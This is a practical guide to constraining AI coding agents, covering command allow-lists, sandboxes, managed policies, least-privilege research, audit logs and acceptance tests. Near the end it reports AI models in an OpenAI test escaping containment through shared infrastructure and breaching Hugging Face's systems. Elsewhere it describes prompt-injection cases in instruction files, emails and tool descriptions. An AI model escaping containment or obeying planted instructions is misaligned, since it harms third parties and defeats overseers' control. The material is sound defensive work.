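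A command that matches an allowed pattern runs outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI's engineers need this because `gh` and `kubectl` require network access and a login, which the sandbox may block. All other commands stay under the ordinary sandbox and approval settings. The last command in the table is harmless, so asking for approval is unnecessary. The team could avoid the request by adding a second pattern or telling the agent to put the option at the end.

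Prefix rules work well for programs like these, where the action appears near the start of the command. But read-only actions can still expose private information. `kubectl get` can display the secrets stored in a cluster if the developer's login permits it, so the agent should use a login that can't read them. `gh pr view` can also return text that an outsider wrote.

Rules can block commands too. A rule against `kubectl delete` will catch an honest mistake, but to block deletion reliably, the team should remove the delete permission from the agent's login.

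### Rules that allow almost anything

Interpreters such as Python and Node run whatever Python or JavaScript code they receive, so permission to use one limits an agent little more than permission to run every command. For example, the Claude Code rule `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts with `python`. It therefore allows any program the agent can write in Python, including one that deletes files or reads keys.

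Many developers have rules like this. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules with much the same effect.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had allowed almost anything. If they are shares of those with a rule, about half of those users had done so, or roughly 24% of all active users. Either way, these rules gave many developers much less protection than they may have expected.

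Developers understandably write broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, to stop permission prompts. Agents often write short scripts, each slightly different, so a rule for one exact command rarely matches the next. Exact rules can also save a password along with the command.

Claude Code's auto mode suspends such broad rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the developer switches to another mode. A team should therefore delete them. It can search its settings for:

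- interpreters, such as `python`, `node` and `ruby`;
- shells, such as `bash` and `zsh`;
- programs that download and run packages, such as `npx`;
- programs that can start other programs, such as `find` and `xargs`.

A rule for the project's own test command has the same effect if the agent can edit the tests. A coding agent is of little use without these commands, so the team should let them run freely inside the sandbox and require approval outside it.

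### The dispute over hand-kept lists

Some companies have stopped listing safe commands. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, which introduces the sandbox in Cursor 2.0, says that broad entries such as `zsh`, and even harmless-looking ones such as `find`, gave agents more access than the company wanted. Cursor built a sandbox rather than much more detailed lists because a sandbox limits what a command can do, however the agent words it, and interrupts the developer less.

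Other companies have replaced their lists with a reviewing model. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and Anthropic says Garner no longer depends on command lists kept by hand. Anthropic sells the product, and its customer story includes no figures for mistakes or interruptions before and after the change.

Lists also take work to maintain. Goel points out that detailed rules require someone to define a complete policy, and that an error can create a security hole or stop something from working. Every new tool or renamed script may need another entry. Developers who get tired of adding them may write a broad rule instead, as many seem to have done, judging by the June figures.

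OpenAI uses command rules alongside a sandbox and Auto-review. A sandbox that permits connections to GitHub usually can't distinguish viewing a pull request from merging one, because both contact the same service, but a command rule can. The rule also produces the same result every time, which a reviewing model may not, and colleagues can review changes to it like any other code. GitHub's cloud agent also combines layers, though its allow-list covers network addresses rather than commands.

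The companies that moved away from lists haven't dropped them completely. When Cursor introduced its sandbox, it went back to the allow-list for models that didn't support sandboxing. Claude Code applies most of a team's rules to a command before the reviewing model evaluates it. Auto mode also has "hard deny" rules, which it enforces even when the user asks for the action, and teams can add their own.

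The critics are right that, inside a well-configured sandbox, most entries in a long list of safe commands save a prompt without adding protection. A short list is still worth keeping for the few actions that reach outside the sandbox. For the ten-person team, it might allow `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, require approval for `git push` and block `gh pr merge`. If developers keep asking for new entries, the sandbox probably blocks something they need every day, and the team should fix that before adding entries.

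### Research on finding the fewest permissions

Several research groups have tried to work out automatically which permissions a task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write rules for each task, covering both tools and their arguments. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest set of account permissions that covers an agent's plan. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes which tools are available at each step. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a repository's instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md`, requests more access than a task needs.

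Their main results measure different things:

| System | Effect on attacks | Effect on harmless work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second test, ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9% | Agents completed about as many tasks as before |
| MiniScope | Not part of its evaluation | Asked for confirmation at a rate of 18% to 60% in simulated use of Gmail, and added at most 7% to the running time |
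| AgenTRIM | Fewer successful attacks than with the defenses built into AgentDojo | Agents completed more tasks than without it, but took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much |
| Aletheia | Flagged all 314 malicious instruction files | Flagged 3 of 85 harmless files (3.5%) |

In Progent's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules let the agent search for that email only. Alice's list includes posting a summary on Slack, the team's chat service, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up Alice's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow Slack messages only to her. If another email then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, no rule allows the agent to follow it.

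*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its own rules. Progent guards against this with a separate program that compares the old and new rules, applies changes that only remove access, and requires approval for any that add access. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo added access, so a person would have had few to review.

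However, the figures of 1.0% and 3.9% come from tests that approved every addition automatically. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. But that person checked a few rules in an experiment, and evidence on permission prompts suggests a busy developer would be less careful. The starting rates of 39.9% and 70.3% come from GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks unaided, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

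Online services group their permissions into scopes, such as reading email or managing it. MiniScope finds the smallest combination of scopes that covers a plan, then asks the user for any that are missing. Commercial language models chose the smallest set only 70% to 83% of the time. MiniScope also found six real connectors with more access than they needed.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop misuse within a scope. For example, if a task requires permission to send email, MiniScope won't prevent the agent from writing to the wrong person. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one best set of permissions. If there are several, the choice depends partly on how someone has weighted the permissions.

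By default, AgenTRIM treats read-only tools as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. The agent keeps all its low-risk tools while it is reading, but gets a high-risk tool only when it proposes using one. A model then checks that call against a short summary of the task so far. The summary draws on tool results, so text planted in those results might still influence it.

Before the agent starts work, AgenTRIM also runs each tool and rewrites its description to match what the tool does. In its tests, this removed hidden instructions from the descriptions and reduced the success rate of attacks that used them to zero. A team could do something similar by reading a server's tool descriptions before approving the server.

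**Aletheia** is the only one of the four built specifically for coding agents. Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the repository's instruction file requires the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. Aletheia lists the permissions the upload needs: reading the archive, running the upload program and contacting the server. It runs the task once with all three and once with each one removed. If the renamed function still passes its tests without access to the server, the task didn't need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file.

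The 314 out of 314 result is impressive but narrow, because every run used the same model and renaming task. A release script that uploads a package has a good reason to contact a server, but the renaming task wouldn't show that. With only 85 harmless files, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 10%. At 3.5%, a company that checked 200 harmless files would have to investigate about seven. At an average of $0.22 per file, the whole check would cost about $44.

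The other systems have had little testing on programming. Each of AgentDojo's tools does one thing, such as sending an email, but a coding agent's shell can do almost anything, so it's much harder to predict what will happen from a rule about tool names. Progent also can't control a product's built-in tools when a team connects it as a proxy, and in many coding agents those include the shell and file tools.

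A team can still use Aletheia's method by hand. In the GitHub example, a developer could save the project's state, remove the tool that lists issues and rerun a typical bug fix from that state. If the tests pass and the pull request looks right, the agent probably doesn't need the tool for that kind of work.

The developer should repeat the test on a few different bugs, since agents can fail for unrelated reasons. If two tools each seem unnecessary, the developer should also run the task without either. The agent may have managed without one only because it had the other.

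## Enforcing the limits across a team and noticing when they fail

If one developer on the ten-person team cuts a GitHub server down to four tools, the other nine still have about 40 until they copy the settings, and any of them can change their copy later. The team needs to install the same limits for everyone from one place, record what its agents do, and regularly test that the limits still work.

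### Why a written policy isn't enforcement

A handbook rule that no agent may read production keys depends on every developer remembering it. Copying the rule into an instruction file includes it in the agent's instructions, but the model can still fail to follow it. To enforce the rule, the team needs a program that blocks the action, and the rule is then only as strong as the team's control over that program.

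Some makers warn that central settings don't reliably enforce limits. Mistral AI's *Admin config* calls the feature "a distribution mechanism, not a security control", because people who control their own command-line tools can bypass it. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* gives a similar warning about the settings that Claude Code downloads. On a laptop the company doesn't manage, a developer can bypass them without administrator rights.

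Settings installed through device management, the software that companies use to configure their computers, are stronger because the operating system can protect the settings file. A developer with administrator rights can still edit it, and in a company of ten, most developers probably have those rights. Managed settings are good at preventing accidents and shortcuts. To prevent something that must never happen, such as an unreviewed merge, the team should use a control on the server, like a branch rule or a token with fewer permissions.

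### What administrators can lock

Anthropic's *Managed settings*, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* and GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* describe what each product enforces:

| | Claude Code (November 2026) | Codex (June 2026) | Copilot (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Administrators can lock** | Permission rules, bypass mode, sandbox limits, MCP servers | Approval policies, sandbox modes, unreadable files, MCP servers | Deny and ask rules, bypass mode, minimum sandbox, MCP servers |
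| **Developers can still change** | The model, unless the policy limits the choice, and any list without a lock | Managed defaults, during a session | The model and the starting permission mode, within the policy |
| **If the policy download fails** | Uses the last saved copy, or usually starts without the downloaded policy if there is none | Uses a valid saved copy, or continues without the downloaded policy | Can fall back to an older saved copy |

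Claude Code and Copilot both have a setting, `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, that requires a fresh download of the remote settings at startup. If the download fails, Claude Code exits and Copilot restricts what it will do. A network outage can therefore stop developers from working.

Codex separates requirements from defaults. Setting `workspace-write` as a default only determines how each session starts. To rule out `danger-full-access`, an administrator has to leave it off the list of allowed sandbox modes in the requirements.

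For the ten-person team, a policy for Claude Code might look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(~/.aws/**)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"] },
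    "network": {
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true,
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org", "packages.example.com"]
    }
  }
}
```

The policy blocks the key folders twice, once for Claude Code's file tool and once for shell commands. It also blocks unlisted addresses without prompting the developer. Sandboxed commands can't reach GitHub under these rules, so developers push finished branches from their own terminals.

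The `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting makes Claude Code ignore every permission rule that developers or projects have written, including rules that block actions. Before turning it on, the team should copy any blocking rules it relies on into the managed policy.

Managed settings can fail in ways that are easy to miss:

- **A second policy can replace the first.** Claude Code looks for a policy on Anthropic's servers, then in device management, then in a file on the machine. By default, it uses the first one it finds and ignores most of the others without a warning. An administrator who has installed the file above on every laptop, and later uses the web console only to set a default model, would switch off most of the file. The `/status` command shows which policy is in force and which ones Claude Code skipped.
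- **Developers can add to some lists.** Claude Code combines many lists from every level, so each list needs its own lock. As of June 2026, Anthropic offered no lock for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.
- **Some sessions never receive the policy.** Anthropic's hosted cloud sessions don't read files on a laptop. A pipeline job that logs in with an API key from Anthropic's developer console doesn't get the settings from the company's claude.ai account, because the two count as separate organizations.

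Copilot has similar gaps. GitHub (2026) warned administrators that "Your governance is only as strong as its least-covered surface" when it extended managed settings to the Copilot app and cloud agent in July 2026. The setting that stops users from bypassing prompts applies only to interactive products. As of November, Copilot's lists of permitted MCP servers didn't cover servers defined in a repository's custom agent profiles.

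### GitHub's organization-wide firewall settings

Until April 2026, the administrators of each repository configured the firewall for Copilot's cloud agent. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* introduced four controls for the whole organization. An organization can:

- turn the firewall on or off everywhere;
- turn the recommended allow-list on or off everywhere;
- add addresses that apply to every repository;
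- decide whether repositories may add addresses of their own.

By default, GitHub left the firewall to be configured in each repository, so an organization that has never opened the settings page may have repositories with no firewall.

The ten-person team should turn the firewall on everywhere, which stops any one repository from switching it off. It should probably also permit repository rules, as long as only one or two people administer the repositories. Each repository can then have its own short list, though its administrators can lengthen it. Without repository rules, the address of the private package has to go on the organization's list, and agents in all 40 repositories can reach it. The team can turn off the recommended list once each repository has its own. The firewall still won't cover setup steps or MCP servers.

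### Records that explain an alert

Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but they don't show why an agent did it. To answer that, the team needs four records:

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Request | What the developer asked for |
| Tool call | What the agent did, and the result |
| Approval decision | Whether a person, a rule or a reviewing model let the action run |
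| Network refusal | Which address a command tried to reach and couldn't |

In May 2026, OpenAI described how it uses such records internally. Its endpoint monitoring software, which watches the programs on each computer, raises an alert when Codex does something unusual. A separate AI agent then checks the Codex logs for the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any decisions about network access. It classifies the event as expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something to escalate, and the security team reviews its analysis.

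Suppose the monitoring software reports that a command on a developer's laptop opened a file of cloud keys. The alert would look the same whether or not the event was harmless. It probably was harmless if the developer had asked the coding tool why a deployment script couldn't log in, and had approved the command. But if the request was for a spelling fix, and the network log shows a refused connection to an unknown address a second later, the team should replace the keys and investigate.

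The team has to turn on most of this logging. As of June 2026, Codex's log export was off by default, and it left out prompt text even when a team turned it on. Copilot has separate switches for identities, prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool output, all off by default.

OpenAI records the text of prompts internally but advises customers not to unless their policy permits it, because prompts can contain source code and private data. A reasonable compromise is to record tool calls and approvals for everyone, and prompts only for unattended agents, since a developer who was present can usually explain what they asked for. Tool arguments and output can contain passwords, so few people should have access to the logs. The agents should not be able to change or delete the logs.

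These records may not reveal that planted text has misled an agent, because every request the agent made may have been authorized. Logs are most useful when a limit has blocked a request or another system has raised an alert.

### Monitoring that stops at the virtual machine

A virtual machine that isolates an agent also blocks the customer's endpoint monitoring, as customers found with Claude Cowork. The monitoring software detects the virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect the files or programs inside. Logs exported afterwards don't replace live monitoring, so Anthropic advises other companies building similar products to plan for this gap early.

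Managed settings can disappear in the same way. If a company requires Cowork to run entirely inside its virtual machine, the policy installed on the laptop isn't present there. A team that moves an agent into a virtual machine or container for safety should check its policy and logs again.

A team that builds its own machine can include the policy file in the image and send out each event as it happens. It can also monitor the proxy that carries the machine's traffic, which shows where the agent connects even when nobody can see inside the machine.

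### An acceptance test

An acceptance test checks that a system does what the team agreed it should. Here the test attempts four forbidden but harmless actions and confirms that each one fails:

| Check | Harmless version | Expected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Contact an unlisted address | Request a page from a domain that the team owns but hasn't listed | The sandbox or firewall blocks the request, and the domain's own log shows no visit |
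| Read a decoy credential file | Put a fake key in a blocked folder, then try to read it with a shell command and with the agent's file tool | Both attempts fail |
| Push to a protected branch | Push an empty commit to the main branch of a practice repository with the same rules as the real ones | GitHub rejects the push, and the branch doesn't change |
| Call an unlisted tool | Connect a small test MCP server that isn't on the approved list and request its one tool | The server doesn't load, or the harness refuses the call |

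Each check should also leave a record. If the sandbox blocks the request but no refusal appears in the log, the logging is broken even though the limit works.

Each test of a forbidden action should be paired with a test of a permitted one, such as downloading a package from a listed registry. Otherwise, the team could mistake a broken network connection for a working block. An agent may also decline to read a credential file because of its training, which doesn't show whether the sandbox would block the read. Someone should therefore run the same command directly in the sandbox too.

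According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, Copilot has its own limits on which branches it can push to. If a test push by Copilot fails, those limits may have stopped it before GitHub's branch rule applied. Pushing again with a developer's own login tests the rule itself.

The team should run the checks on every laptop and in every kind of cloud environment it uses. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* recommends noting the product, the signed-in account, the harness and the machine for each test. Without these notes, it's hard to tell later why a check passed in one place and failed in another.

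The team should repeat the test after every update to an agent, its settings or its container image. Anthropic's proxy stopped limiting pushes to one branch between July and November 2026, and a team that had tested only in July would have missed the change. Developers should restart their agents before each test, because Claude Code's minimum-version setting stops an old version from starting but doesn't end a session already running. If any check fails, the team should stop unattended work in that environment until the check passes.

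### What 60 clean trials show

A sandbox rule that works once on a machine should work there every time, so one test per machine and type of session is usually enough. A reviewing model is less predictable, so it needs many trials, and it could still fail later even if it passes them all.

If a reviewing model lets through a proportion *p* of dangerous actions and the trials are independent, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of stopping all *n* dangerous actions in a test. A model with a 5% miss rate would therefore pass a 60-trial test about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). By the usual 95% standard, 60 clean trials rule out miss rates above about 5%, but not lower ones.

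Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit:

| Clean, independent trials | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 26% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

For 10 trials the approximation gives 30%, which is a little too high.

As in the Trajectory Labs test, repeats of one request don't count as independent trials, so the team should vary the action, the wording and the repository. A small team will rarely run 300 varied trials, so testing alone can't show that a reviewing model is safe enough to protect a production database. The team can keep the database password away from the agent instead.

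### Containment failures reported in 2026

Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic show how containment can fail even at the companies that build the agents.

In July, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI says the models, which ran with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and accessed other organizations' systems. One of these systems belonged to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

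Hugging Face caught the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

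The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI says it has taken measures to prevent a repeat.

**Anthropic's February exercise and Claude Cowork.** In the two Anthropic cases described earlier, the stolen cloud credentials and the uploads to an attacker's account, the data left by a route that was open to the agent. An internal exercise revealed the first problem, and an outside report revealed the second. When Anthropic's staff discussed the February prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and might pick it up. Anthropic added distinctive text to the thread so that it would notice if one did. A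 team investigating planted instructions should be just as careful about where it pastes them.

The Hugging Face attack came from evaluations with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic staged the February exercise, so these incidents can't show how often an ordinary coding agent would break out while upgrading a dependency. They are more useful for deciding how to build containers. In July, the weak point was infrastructure that several agents shared. A team running 40 upgrades at once has the same arrangement on a small scale if its containers can all write to a shared disk or package cache. Giving each container its own copy, or making the shared one read-only, removes that route.

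The Hugging Face case also shows the harm in leaving a warning unanswered. A small team can decide in advance who is allowed to stop every cloud agent, and make sure that person can do so without asking anyone.

### Warning signs and responses

OpenAI uses its Codex logs to see how often the sandbox blocks a command or asks for approval, and which MCP servers people use. The ten-person team can count the same things each week and compare the results with its own earlier weeks, because the normal number of refusals depends on the work.

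Agents outside the approved tiers are harder to count, since they may send no logs. Most of GitHub's Copilot policies apply only to people whose licence comes from the company, so a developer with a personal plan can fall outside them. GitHub offers a separate policy that blocks the cloud agent in the company's repositories whatever plan the developer has. OpenAI forces its own staff to log in to Codex through the company's workspace, which keeps their activity in its logs. The team can also look for commits that name an agent as co-author but match no recorded session.

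| Warning sign | What it may mean | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The list of exceptions keeps growing | The limits don't fit the work, or developers are widening them to avoid prompts | Delete entries that have no owner, and change the sandbox for needs that keep coming back |
| Refusals fall to zero | Agents no longer run into the limit, or an update has switched off the limit or its log | Run the acceptance test the same day, and pause unattended agents if a check fails |
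| Refusals rise suddenly | A new package or an update needs a new address, or an agent is following planted instructions | Read the requests behind the refusals before permitting anything |
| One machine stops sending logs | The developer is away, the settings didn't load, or the agent moved into a virtual machine | Check which policy is in force on that machine |
| Somebody starts an agent outside the approved tier | The approved tools are too slow or can't do the task | Stop the agent, find out what it could reach, replace any exposed secrets, and then fix the reason the developer went around the rules |
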